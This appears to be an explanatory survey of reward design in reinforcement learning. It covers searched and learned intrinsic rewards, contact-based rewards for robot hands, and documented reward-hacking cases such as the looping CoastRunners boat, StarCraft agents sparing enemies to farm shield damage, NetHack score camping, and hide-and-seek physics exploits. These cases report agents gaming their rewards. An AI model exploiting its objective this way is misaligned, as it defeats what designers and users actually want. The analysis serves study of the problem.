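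The best reward also led the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. This was efficient because, on average, the trip took fewer than 10 steps and an open box took 10 steps to close. With the fitness-based reward, the agent mostly waited beside one box. Some other rewards kept both boxes open even more often, but then the agent didn't take the time to eat. This is the same failure as the mug-clutching arm, and the search rejected those rewards because it scored them by how many meals the agent ate.

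The small negative rewards for hunger work differently. The agent's initial estimates are close to zero, but a penalty of 0.05 at every step adds up to −5 over an endless life. Actions the agent hasn't tried therefore look better than those it has, so it explores. This prior is a starting guess that fades. In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy. The extra reward for opening boxes is a lasting preference, so one reward function can contain both kinds of prior.

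In a second experiment in the 2009 paper, the search had to balance such preferences finely. The agent gained fitness only by eating, but it could not eat while thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, even though drinking added no fitness. The best extra penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some rewards with a stronger preference for drinking kept the agent from eating often enough.

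If an agent could immediately find the best policy for any reward, the designer's measure would be the best reward to give it, because no policy can score higher on a measure than the one that maximises it. Real agents have limited time and explore inefficiently. In the 20-step corridor, a random walker needs 400 moves on average to reach the reward. If it has only 300 moves, there is about an even chance that it never gets there. Raising the reward at the end won't help it get there, but rewarding each forward step will. The box agent is also limited because it discounts future rewards, while the fitness function counts every meal equally. The best reward compensates for such limitations, so it depends on the agent as well as the task, and a reward that suits a weak learner may not suit a stronger one.

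Training within one lifetime can't remove a preference selected in this way. The reward captures what all the environments share, such as food being in boxes, and the agent learns what differs between them, such as which corners the boxes are in. If the shared facts change, the designer has to search for a reward function again.

Both experiments show that the effect is possible, but they don't measure how common it is. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability by experiment so that visiting both boxes would be worthwhile. They also used their experience with these environments to decide which reward values to test.

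### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Testing every candidate is feasible for a reward with a few settings, but not for a neural network. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used gradients instead. In each lifetime, an agent started with a random policy and trained only on the output of a reward network, whose input was the whole history of that lifetime. Each change to the policy was a differentiable function of the rewards, so the researchers could calculate how a small change in the reward network would alter the policy, and how that would alter the task reward the agent went on to collect. They then adjusted the reward network to increase the task reward over the whole lifetime. Only the reward network carried over to the next lifetime.

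In one test, each lifetime lasted 200 episodes, and the agent had to find and exploit an invisible goal whose location changed only between lifetimes. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight there. A standard novelty bonus kept encouraging exploration even after the agent had found the goal. In another test, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The network learned to penalise the agent's current behaviour a few episodes before each swap, which made the policy more random and helped the agent adjust faster.

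These rewards make it harder to say whether training removes a prior's effect. The network is fixed during a lifetime, but the reward it outputs depends on what has happened so far. An exploration bonus can therefore end when it is no longer useful, provided that the network learned from earlier lifetimes when that happens.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the learned reward with a behavioural prior, RL², which transfers a trained policy instead of a reward. RL² did better when the new agents worked exactly like the old ones. It performed well from the start, whereas an agent with the learned reward still had to learn how to move. But when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, RL² did poorly and the learned reward remained useful. The learned reward also helped agents with additional diagonal moves and agents that used Q-learning, although the reward network had been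 trained with a different algorithm. The reward could transfer because it depended on changes in the agent's situation, not on particular actions. All of these tests were in small grid worlds.

### A searched reward and a reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested what happens when a new environment offers a shortcut that was not there during the search. The candidate rewards had four "needs", linked to seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling a door or box. Each need h started an episode at 0.5 and fell when its event occurred. The reward was the decrease in

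V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

For each need, the search set the weight w, how much the need fell when its event occurred, and how fast it refilled, for twelve numbers in all. The reward is almost a potential difference with Φ = −V, but it lacks the factor γ and does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If all the weights are positive, an episode's total reward can't exceed the starting value of V.

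Metoyer compared two search methods with 120 candidates each. One was CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates new candidates around successful ones, and the other drew candidates at random. Metoyer used each candidate to train agents on two tasks, with three runs per task, then retested the top three from each method with ten new runs per task and kept the best one from each method. The two searches took 1,560 training runs of about 2 million steps each, including the retests.

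The final comparison added a third task, KeyCorridor, that neither search had used. In this task, the agent has to find a key, open a locked door and pick up an object. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 20 runs reliably solved the task by the end.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
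| Task reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Selected by random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

The CMA-ES reward transferred to KeyCorridor in that it clearly beat the novelty bonus and the task reward alone. But it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, while the hand-designed reward solved it every time. On KeyCorridor, the hand-designed reward covered only new views, picking up a key and opening the locked door. The CMA-ES reward covered only the first door opened, whatever its kind. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that the agent may have collected this reward on another door before reaching the locked one.

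CMA-ES, the more sophisticated search, had no clear advantage over random search on the training tasks. The CMA-ES winner's score fell from 0.692 in the search to 0.596 in the retest, perhaps partly because the search selected lucky runs. The random-search winner's score rose from 0.610 to 0.632.

Metoyer created the shortcut by making an action that normally does nothing in these tasks reset all four needs to zero. With the CMA-ES reward, taking this action at the start of an episode immediately gives a reward of 0.64, the most the needs can contribute in total. New agents trained on DoorKey with this action available averaged 0.136, compared with 0.829 without it, and solved the task in 4 of 20 runs instead of all 20. The 0.136 average is lower than the 0.286 for the task reward alone, though those runs used different random seeds and Metoyer did not test the difference statistically.

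Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice among seven actions, and their behaviour was still fairly random. The problem may lie in the reward formula, in which the needs for picking up, dropping and toggling never refill. After one press, those events give no further reward for the rest of the episode, so the agent has received the reward but lost the guidance towards the key and the door.

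This doesn't fit neatly with either a starting guess or a lasting preference, and Metoyer's earlier study of a hand-designed reward makes the mismatch clearer. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents with a reset action solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. Solving the task was still the best policy. An episode without a solution could earn at most 0.75, while on each of 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a solution worth at least 1.46 that used the reset once or twice. In a simplified grid, using the reset raised the best possible return by as little as 0.012. Metoyer made most of these calculations after the experiments, and they assume an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it.

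So the stated reward still favoured the intended behaviour, but 2 million steps of training did not produce it. A penalty of 0.01 per press barely helped, with 3 of 20 runs solved. A penalty of 0.1 restored success in every run. In the later study, the search could not favour rewards that would withstand the reset, because none of its training runs included it. Metoyer recommends adding the shortcuts a designer can anticipate to the environments used for selection, and choosing tasks that differ more in structure.

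## What do rewards for contact and object interaction teach?

Metoyer's grid-world agents could pick up a key with a single action, but a robot hand has to reach the object and then touch it in a useful way. In *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), each action of the simulated arm and hand consists of 22 numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and 16 for the finger joints. If the agent picks these numbers at random, a finger rarely touches the object. Until one does, the object stays where it is, so the agent learns nothing about how the object moves or how to grip it.

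Even hindsight experience replay (HER), a standard method for sparse rewards, has this problem. HER relabels a failed attempt as if the goal had been wherever the object ended up, which turns the failure into an example of success. Vulin, Christen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* that this has no effect while the object doesn't move. The relabelled attempts only show that an untouched object stays in place.

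Interaction rewards give the agent something to learn from before it first succeeds. What it learns depends on exactly which events earn the reward.

### Four designs compared

The table lists four basic reward designs, each with a weight w, and the behaviour that would earn the most under each if the agent received no other reward.

| Design | Reward at each step | Best behaviour if nothing else earns reward |
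|---|---|---|
| Distance | −w · (distance from hand to object) | Go to the object and stay there |
| Contact indicator | w while the hand touches the object, otherwise 0 | Touch the object soon and never let go |
| Summed contact force | w · (sum of the forces on the sensors) | Press as hard as possible for as long as possible |
| Contact novelty | w / √(n + 1) for a contact that has occurred n times before | Keep changing which finger touches which part |

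With the distance reward, a hand 1 mm from the mug earns almost as much as a hand that is gripping it, so the agent has little reason to make contact. In most of their tasks, Liu and colleagues use a variant that rewards the agent only when a point on the hand gets closer to the object than it has been before in that episode, so hovering earns nothing more. In the single-arm tasks, the weight is 20 per metre and progress is counted from a distance of 30 cm, so the total can't exceed 6.

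Small changes in how a contact indicator defines contact can change the best policy. If every step of contact earns the reward, the best policy is to hold on, like the arm that clutched the mug. If only new touches earn it, the agent does best by letting go and touching again as fast as possible. The force reward adds a risk of damage, because pressing harder earns more. With contact novelty, no single contact keeps earning reward for long, but the reward encourages variety even when the task doesn't need it.

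### A bonus for enough force

Vulin and colleagues put force sensors on the gripper of a simulated arm with seven joints. They avoided the problem with raw force by using a threshold:

r = 0.75 · [object at the goal] + 0.25 · [total force so far > threshold]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold was 10 newtons for picking up and pushing an object, and 3 newtons for sliding, where the arm has to knock a puck towards a goal beyond its reach. The force readings add up over the episode, so either a long light touch or a short hard one is enough. Once the total passes the threshold, the arm receives the bonus until the episode ends, whatever it does.

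Pressing harder therefore earns nothing extra once the total is over the threshold. The agent can still gain 0.25 for each step earlier it makes contact, but it gains 0.75 for each step earlier it reaches the goal. If we ignore discounting, a clumsy grab increases the return only if it brings the bonus forward by more than three steps for every step it delays success.

Vulin and colleagues compared their method with HER, using the same learning algorithm for both. They made the standard tasks harder by spreading the goals over a larger area. They also removed a simplification from the original pick-and-place task, in which half the goals were on the table, where the arm can often succeed by pushing instead of grasping. HER struggled with the harder versions of pick-and-place and pushing, while the full method converged on all three tasks within about 800 to 1,200 episodes. On the original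 tasks, both methods reached similar success rates, but the new one got there sooner.

Giving the agent the force readings alone usually changed little, but adding the reward bonus improved learning substantially. The bonus helped least with sliding, where the arm has to prepare a precise swing before a very short contact.

Vulin and colleagues also changed how the agent trained on its stored experience. It sampled episodes with contact more often, and within them it gave ten times the weight to moments after the force threshold was reached. For picking up objects, this change alone worked about as well as combining it with the bonus. This is useful for avoiding reward hacking because choosing which experience to train on doesn't change the stated reward. For pushing and sliding, the combination converged faster than the bonus alone. All these experiments used a simulation with one object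 in the scene.

### Counting which finger touches what

A contact reward based only on a force threshold doesn't distinguish a fingertip on the rim of a mug from a knuckle against its side. This may not matter much for a two-fingered gripper, but a hand with many joints can touch an object in many ways, most of them useless for the task. ContactExplorer rewards the agent for trying different ways of touching the object.

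Liu and colleagues divide the object's surface into regions, 32 in most tasks, and count how often each finger has touched each region. A finger counts as touching if its nearest marked point is within half a centimetre of the object and the force exceeds 0.01 newtons. At each step, the hand gets a contact score

S = (1/F) · Σ 1/√(n + 1)

where F is the number of fingers, the sum runs over the fingers in contact, and n is the number of earlier contacts between that finger and that region. The reward is

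α · max(0, S − best S so far in this episode)

with α = 200 in most tasks. Suppose a hand has four fingers, and two of them touch regions that they have never touched before. Then S is 0.5 and the reward is 100. Letting go and repeating the touch earns nothing, because S does not exceed its previous best. If three fingers later touch new regions at once, S rises to 0.75 and the agent gets another 50. The counts carry over from one episode to the next. A finger that has touched a region 99 times before adds only a tenth of what it added the first time.

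The same contact may be needed again once the object has moved. A neural network therefore compresses the object's current and goal positions into a short binary code, and each code has its own set of counts. A five-bit code groups object states into up to 32 clusters. Moving the object into a new cluster makes familiar contacts worth trying again. Liu and colleagues tested this with a box that the robot had to push one way from one starting position and the opposite way from another. The agent succeeded every time with separate counts, but only 18% of the time with a single set, typically because it learned only one of the two directions.

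None of this guides a hand that is still in the air. A further reward therefore draws each finger towards parts of the object that it has rarely touched. It adds up, over several hundred points on the surface,

1/√(n + 1) · exp(−distance / 3 cm)

and again pays only for improvements within the episode. A point 3 cm away counts for 37% of its full weight, and one 9 cm away for 5%. In the tasks with clutter or walls, a point behind an obstacle counts for nothing, which keeps the reward from drawing a finger into the obstacle.

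Combining the two rewards raised average success from 36% with either alone to 88% on a task where the hand has to get a cube out of a container with gaps too narrow for a finger. On the easier task of pulling one object out of a row, each reward alone already reached about 90%.

### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues compared ContactExplorer with four baselines. One used the task reward only. Another added a bonus for rarely visited states, counted with a similar binary code. A third rewarded contact forces that a network failed to predict, and the last rewarded unfamiliar distances between hand and object. These are the average success rates in percent over five training runs:

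| Task | Task reward only | State counts | Force prediction error | Distance novelty | ContactExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull an object from a row | 77 | 77 | 68 | 91 | 96 |
| Get a cube out of a container | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Turn an object in the hand | 78 | 78 | 77 | 79 | 86 |
| Open an object with two hands | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 96 |
| Lift a board with two hands | 36 | 16 | 38 | 18 | 80 |
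| Grasp an object | 68 | 72 | 61 | 44 | 79 |
| Lift a cube from a packed bin | 53 | 59 | 61 | 62 | 77 |
| Average | 58 | 56 | 56 | 54 | 86 |

The container and board tasks account for two thirds of ContactExplorer's gain over the task reward. On the other five tasks, the gain averaged 13 points. Board results also varied between runs of the same baseline, with standard deviations of 31 to 46 points, so some runs learned the task and others hardly did.

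The "task reward only" baseline includes a reward for bringing the hand closer to the object, except in the task of turning an object already in the hand. The table therefore measures what contact novelty adds to distance shaping, rather than to a sparse reward. In the container task, the distance reward alone was useless. Distance novelty did worse on average than the plain task reward, although it did better on three tasks. Liu and colleagues say it did poorly because a hand can earn it by approaching an object without touching it.

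They also helped the baseline by starting each attempt with the hand near the cube's surface. This raised its success in the container from 0 to 33%, still far below the 88% that ContactExplorer reached from the ordinary starting position. In separate tests with five different robot hands, ContactExplorer roughly doubled consecutive successes at turning objects for most hands. Grasping left less room for improvement because most hands already did it well.

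To test on a real robot, Liu and colleagues trained a second network to imitate 1,000 successful simulated attempts, with only camera images and joint positions as input. They ran 30 trials of pulling an object from a row. The robot exposed the target in 23 trials, compared with 11 for a robot trained with only the task reward. It carried the target to the goal in 10 trials, compared with 1. Much of the remaining difficulty was in catching and holding the object once it was free, and the robot sometimes went for the wrong object.

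### When touching became the whole job

In their 1999 paper on shaping, Ng and colleagues described an agent learning to play soccer. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball because possession is important. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

As with the circling bicycle, collecting a small reward repeatedly can be worth more than reaching the goal. Suppose a goal is worth 10 and takes 100 steps, each touch of the ball is worth 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. At the start, the goal is worth 3.66, plus a little for touches on the way. An agent that vibrates forever, touching the ball on every second step, gets about 5.03. A good kick would send the ball away and end the touch rewards.

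Ivaylo Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Accounts differ on exactly what they rewarded. According to Krakovna and colleagues, they rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. The arm learned to flip the red brick over, which raised its bottom face from the table to the height of one brick, about where it would be on top of the blue brick. If the bricks are equally tall, flipping scores as well as stacking and is much easier.

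A reward for the height of the brick's centre would have distinguished lifting from flipping, because flipping barely changes that height. Liu and colleagues avoided a similar problem in the board-lifting task by measuring the height of the board's lowest point, so that tipping up one edge earns nothing.

Force sensors can register the wrong contact. Vulin and colleagues found that sensor placement was crucial, because with poorly placed sensors the arm could collect the bonus by pushing on the table. Their reward formula includes a sum of forces but does not identify the object that causes them. They suggested that cameras or proximity sensors might reduce the problem. ContactExplorer gets the positions of the fingers and the object from its simulator, so its definition of contact also requires the finger to be near the object's surface.

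A walking robot can also earn reward through the wrong kind of contact with the ground. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that Batra and colleagues trained in 2024. After the researchers removed the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell, it learned to move on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule had made an upright gait necessary, although it appeared only to set when an attempt ended. Such rules are common. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) ended an episode when a humanoid's head came within 0.9 m of its feet or, in another version, within 1.1 m of the ground. Even so, the paper reports that humanoids were prone to exploiting gaps in the task specification, with gaits it calls entertaining but visually unsatisfactory.

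Rewarding only the final result doesn't prevent this kind of shortcut. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 51 cm humanoid robot to play one-against-one soccer. In one experiment they rewarded goals, penalised conceding, and left out the shaping rewards and the separate training in getting up and scoring. The agent never learned to stand, and instead rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg.

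When Haarnoja and colleagues restored the shaping rewards, including a penalty for being on the ground, the agent got up and then stood still. Walking would have earned it more reward, so this was a failure to learn rather than reward hacking. They concluded that learning to get up and to play at the same time was too hard, so they trained the two skills separately and then combined them.

### Choosing the weights

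An interaction reward can be small, as in the final version of the soccer robot's reward. A goal was worth 1,000. At each step, the agent received 0.05 times its speed towards the ball and 0.1 times its forward speed, in metres per second. Smaller terms rewarded an upright posture and penalised strain on the knees.

The robot acts 40 times a second, so walking a metre towards the ball earns 40 · 0.05 = 2, and walking diagonally across the 5 by 4 m pitch would earn about 13. If the agent could chase the ball forever at 0.57 m/s, the speed that the real robot reached, it would get 0.0285 per step, which adds up to 2.85 with γ = 0.99. The robot can keep chasing after it reaches the ball, because it can push the ball ahead and follow it, and ramps at the edges return the ball to the pitch. It is unclear from the published description whether walking away from the ball is penalised. If it isn't,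 the robot could also earn reward by walking back and forth, as the bicycle agent did.

In the full game a goal ends the episode, so an agent that scores loses at most 2.85 in future chasing reward and gains 1,000. The chasing reward's weight of 0.05 would have to be about 350 times larger, or 17.5, before holding back brought more reward than scoring.

The balance changes if scoring takes a long time. Suppose the robot could score only after standing still for a while, perhaps to wait for an opening. At the start, a goal scored after n steps of waiting is worth 1,000 · 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 2.85, the value of continuous chasing, after about 583 steps, or 14.6 seconds. Adding the reward for forward speed raises the value of chasing to 8.55 and lowers the limit to 11.8 seconds. Episodes last up to 50 seconds, so an agent trained on this reward could in theory keep chasing when it should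 wait to score.

The small term can also dominate when scoring is unlikely. A goal that takes 5 seconds is worth 134 at the start. If the agent has to give up chasing while it tries, the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 2% of the time. At the start of training it succeeds far less often than that, so the speed rewards determine what the agent learns. This is what they are for, and their influence shrinks as the agent begins to score. (The advantage of a goal may be smaller in practice, because the network that estimated returns could only output values between −150 and 150. Even 150 is more than 50 times 2.85.)

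When Haarnoja and colleagues removed the reward for forward speed, the agent failed to learn the scoring skill. When they removed only the reward for approaching the ball, it learned more slowly at first but ended up slightly better. In the full game, with a capable opponent, removing that reward made the final performance slightly worse. The vibrating agent's behaviour did not appear in either setting.

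A weight can also be too low to help. Liu and colleagues varied both of ContactExplorer's rewards together on the container task:

| Weight α | Success after full training |
|---|---|
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 200 (standard) | 88% |
| 400 | 89% |
| 800 | 56% |

In this task, the reward for success is 4,000 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so delaying success by one step reduces its discounted value by about 40. The largest possible contact reward, for touching new regions with every finger at once, is 200, which would offset only about five steps of delay. In the task of opening an object with two hands, the reward for success is only 200, so an agent that had never touched the object could earn as much from novel contact as from finishing. The weights alone don't ensure that the agent pursues success in that task, but it still succeeded 96% of the time because the reward for contact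 shrinks with repetition.

### Paying once, paying on condition, and fading

Designers can cap the total reward for contact so that further contact adds nothing. ContactExplorer does this by rewarding only improvements on the best score so far. Without discounting, the total contact reward for an episode is α times the best score, however often the hand lets go and touches the object again. A soccer agent with such a reward would gain nothing by vibrating against the ball.

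*Kick-motion Training with DQN in AI Soccer Environment* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result with a penalty. The wheeled robot loses 0.1 at every step until it first touches the ball, so later touches don't reduce the penalty further. An episode lasts 40 steps, so a robot that never touches the ball loses 4. A central hit earns up to 3 and a hit at full speed about 10, so a good kick is worth much more than mere contact.

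A cap does not make the agent do anything useful after the contact. Another approach makes contact a condition for other rewards. In the single-arm ContactExplorer tasks, the reward for moving an object towards its goal counts only while a fingertip touches the object or the object rests on a permitted surface. When the robot must pull an object from a row, the object must also not be touching its neighbours. In the container task, the object may touch the floor and one wall but not the other three, so dragging it against the wrong wall earns no reward for movement, even if it gets closer to the goal. Each task needs its own conditions, and a designer has to know the task well to write them.

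The soccer robot's reward also depends on its situation. In the full game, a robot on the ground gets a fixed penalty and no positive rewards, even for a goal scored at that moment. The earlier agent's solution of rolling to the ball and knocking it in with a leg would therefore earn no positive reward.

A contact reward can also depend on timing. In *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025), a humanoid's foot counts as touching the ground if the force exceeds 1 newton. The robot earns the reward only when contact matches the planned gait, in which each foot should be down for the first 55% of its cycle and up for the rest. When it is supposed to be walking, the robot can't earn the full reward by keeping both feet on the ground, which would match the plan 55% of the time, or by sliding along on its hips with its feet in the air, which would match it 45% of the time.

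Finally, the reward for contact can fade, as it does in ContactExplorer when the counts rise. Once each finger has touched the region it is touching 10,000 times, the most the hand can earn has fallen from 200 to 2. Liu and colleagues never reset the counts during training, so the agent gradually moves from exploring to using what it has found. But fading is a problem for tasks that repeat the same contact with the object in the same position, as turning a crank might, because the counts for that position are already high and the repetition earns little.

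Fading can also depend on how well the agent performs. Haarnoja and colleagues at first pushed the soccer robot to imitate skills it had learned separately, then reduced that pressure to zero once its expected return passed a set level. A designer could fade a contact reward in the same way, without guessing in advance how many episodes the agent will need it.

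## What shortcuts have agents found, and why did they pay?

An agent has little reason to repeat a contact when the reward for it fades or stops. Some of the best-known shortcuts come from rewards that neither fade nor stop. Others come from novelty bonuses, or from environments that allow behavior their designers didn't anticipate.

### Rewards that an agent can collect again

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people would try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward was the score, which researchers assumed would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared.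 It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

Circling can score more than racing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the course has 60 targets and takes 1,200 steps, and a racing boat hits every target. If a lap of the lagoon takes 45 steps and hits three targets, a circling boat hits one every 15 steps, or 80 in 1,200 steps, and it can keep scoring after the racing boat has finished.

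Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Making the target reward potential-based would not have been enough, because the agent had no separate reward for finishing and every policy would have been equally good. The designers would also have had to reward finishing. Dharna and colleagues point out that the layout mattered too. Without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the same reward would probably not have led to endless circling.

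OpenAI did not report a fix for this agent, but it suggested three lines of research: imitating human players, asking people to rate the agent's episodes, and learning the usual goal from many similar games. It warned that the last could also go wrong, since an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as minor where it is dangerous. A more direct fix would be to reward each target only once per race and add a large reward for finishing.

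The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the other side. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced it as a test of cooperation, including skills such as concentrating fire on one enemy without wasting shots on a unit that is already dying. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a reward for winning alone is too hard to learn from in most battles. The designers therefore also rewarded damage and kills. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists rewards of 10 for each kill and 200 for victory, in addition to the reward for damage.

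Each unit of one race, the Protoss, has a shield that attackers must destroy before they can reduce the unit's health. The shield regenerates after a set time out of combat (*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover, and attack them again.

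Suppose the last enemy has 100 points of health and normally 50 of shield, and the agents have just destroyed the shield. If attacks take no time, killing the unit now earns 100 + 10 + 200 = 310. If the agents wait n steps for the shield to recover, they can earn another 50 and then the same 310. With γ = 0.99, waiting is better if

0.99ⁿ · 360 > 310

which is true for waits of up to 14 steps. After destroying the shield again, the agents face the same choice as before, so if waiting pays once, it pays every time. The best policy is then to put off victory until just before the time limit.

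Like the circling bicycle agent, the StarCraft agents gain reward for progress and lose none when it is undone. If the designers subtracted the points that enemies regain, the damage reward would be a potential difference, apart from the factor γ, with Φ equal to minus the enemies' total health and shield. Dharna and colleagues say the exploit was later patched but don't explain how. The patch may not have removed the reward for regenerated points. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, explains that SMAC scales its rewards to keep returns between 0 and 20, but that returns can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate.

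In NetHack, the agents' reward was usually the game score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. During a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of trying to win. Dharna and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

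The agent's skill can determine whether such camping earns more points than going deeper. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step on the early levels and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at each step, so it collects about 10,000 points before it dies. If it earns 3 points per step on deeper levels but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying at each step, it will collect only about 6,000. A better player who cuts that risk to 1 in 5,000 will collect about 15,000 and should go deeper. Designers could reward new levels more and early monsters less, but they would still have to guess how much each level contributes to winning.

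### Rewards for novelty

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, an adventure game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before an important success such as beating a gym leader. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for reaching new screens. His program shrank each screen image and compared it with the images it had stored. If no stored image was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new one.

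At first this worked well, and the agent soon left its starting room. Once outside, it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, animated flowers and walking characters kept combining to produce new screens. If the water has 8 frames, the flowers have 4, and three characters can each stand in any of 10 places, a single view can produce 8 · 4 · 10³ = 32,000 different images. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that he solved the problem by raising the threshold for novelty, so that the animations no longer counted as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. With a higher threshold, however, the program may also treat two different places as the same if they look alike.

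This is an example of the "noisy TV" problem. An agent that earns reward for unfamiliar or unpredictable sights could spend all its time in front of a television showing random noise. Pokémon's animations would eventually run out of new combinations, but random noise stays unpredictable forever. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the Pokémon agent would have avoided the trap if it had received a description of the scene, such as "there are flowers here", instead of pixels. They add that the problem might then reappear with descriptions, for example if an agent could keep getting new sentences from a talkative character.

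A better measure of novelty might therefore seem to be the answer. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that several standard intrinsic rewards can favour poor exploration even when the agent knows exactly how the noise behaves. They imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose between two permanent modes:

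- Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display stays off.
- Play gives no such information, but the display responds to the agent's buttons with digits and colours. The colours are random, and the agent already knows the rule that produces them.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. Inspection is the better way to explore. An agent that has inspected misses nothing by having the display off, because it can simulate the display by tossing coins, but an agent that has chosen play can't work out what it would have learned by inspecting. The alarm may still ring later, however long it stays silent.

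Viteri and colleagues turn this into a general test. One policy explores at least as well as another if someone could use the first policy's observations to generate what the second would have observed, as accurately as they like, whichever world they are in. If a policy inspects with probability s, the worst-case error in reproducing the inspection result is (1 − s)/2. A policy that always plays has an error of ½, which is no better than guessing.

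Yet playing earns more under three common kinds of intrinsic reward. The machine produces only four different symbols, and after the start, display readings alternate with alarm readings. Over 10,000 steps without discounting, the rewards come to roughly the following:

| Reward | What earns it | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 1/√(n + 1) for a symbol the agent has seen n times | 200 | 370 |
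| Surprise | −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to what it observed | 3 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Empowerment | Information that the agent's actions carry about a later observation | 0 bits | 5,000 bits |

After inspection, almost every reading is a zero, so the count bonus soon becomes small. Play spreads the readings over all four symbols. It also adds one bit of surprise at every second step, because the colour is a fair coin toss that the agent can't learn to predict. Empowerment rises because the buttons control the digit, although the agent learns nothing about the alarm by pressing them. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips inspection with the count bonus if the total covers at least 64 steps, and with surprise or empowerment for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

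Some rewards for changing the agent's beliefs also have optimal policies that explore badly. But rewarding the total information gained, without discounting, always favours a policy that explores strictly better if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a positive probability.

These results concern optimal policies, and Viteri and colleagues do not claim that an agent in training would behave this way. They also built the environment to expose the problem. The choice at the start is permanent, whereas the Pokémon agent could have left the flowers at any time. In less contrived tasks, intrinsic rewards often help, as they did in DoorKey and *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the alarm machine shows that under some of these rewards the optimal policy itself seeks noise, so a more accurate predictor or a more thorough learning algorithm will not remove the attraction.

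### Gaps in the environment

Even a reward that matches the intended objective can lead to a shortcut if the environment allows something the designer assumed was impossible. In 2020, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described two teams of agents that played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable blocks, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden, and seekers earned it for finding them. The hiders had a head start.

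In an early version of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edges. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They always won, so the researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to block the entrances to rooms, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, which was the kind of invention the researchers had hoped for.

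The seekers also found that they could jump from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, so an agent on top of a box could keep moving. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall and out of the game. Neither trick conflicted with the stated reward. Surfing got the seekers into a shelter they couldn't enter on foot, and removing the ramps took away one of the seekers' ways in. Dharna and colleagues don't describe a repair for either bug. A designer could fix surfing without changing the reward by letting agents push only against the ground.

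The StarCraft agents also found a gap of this kind. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early SMAC experiments without shaping rewards. The reward rose steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought quite well.

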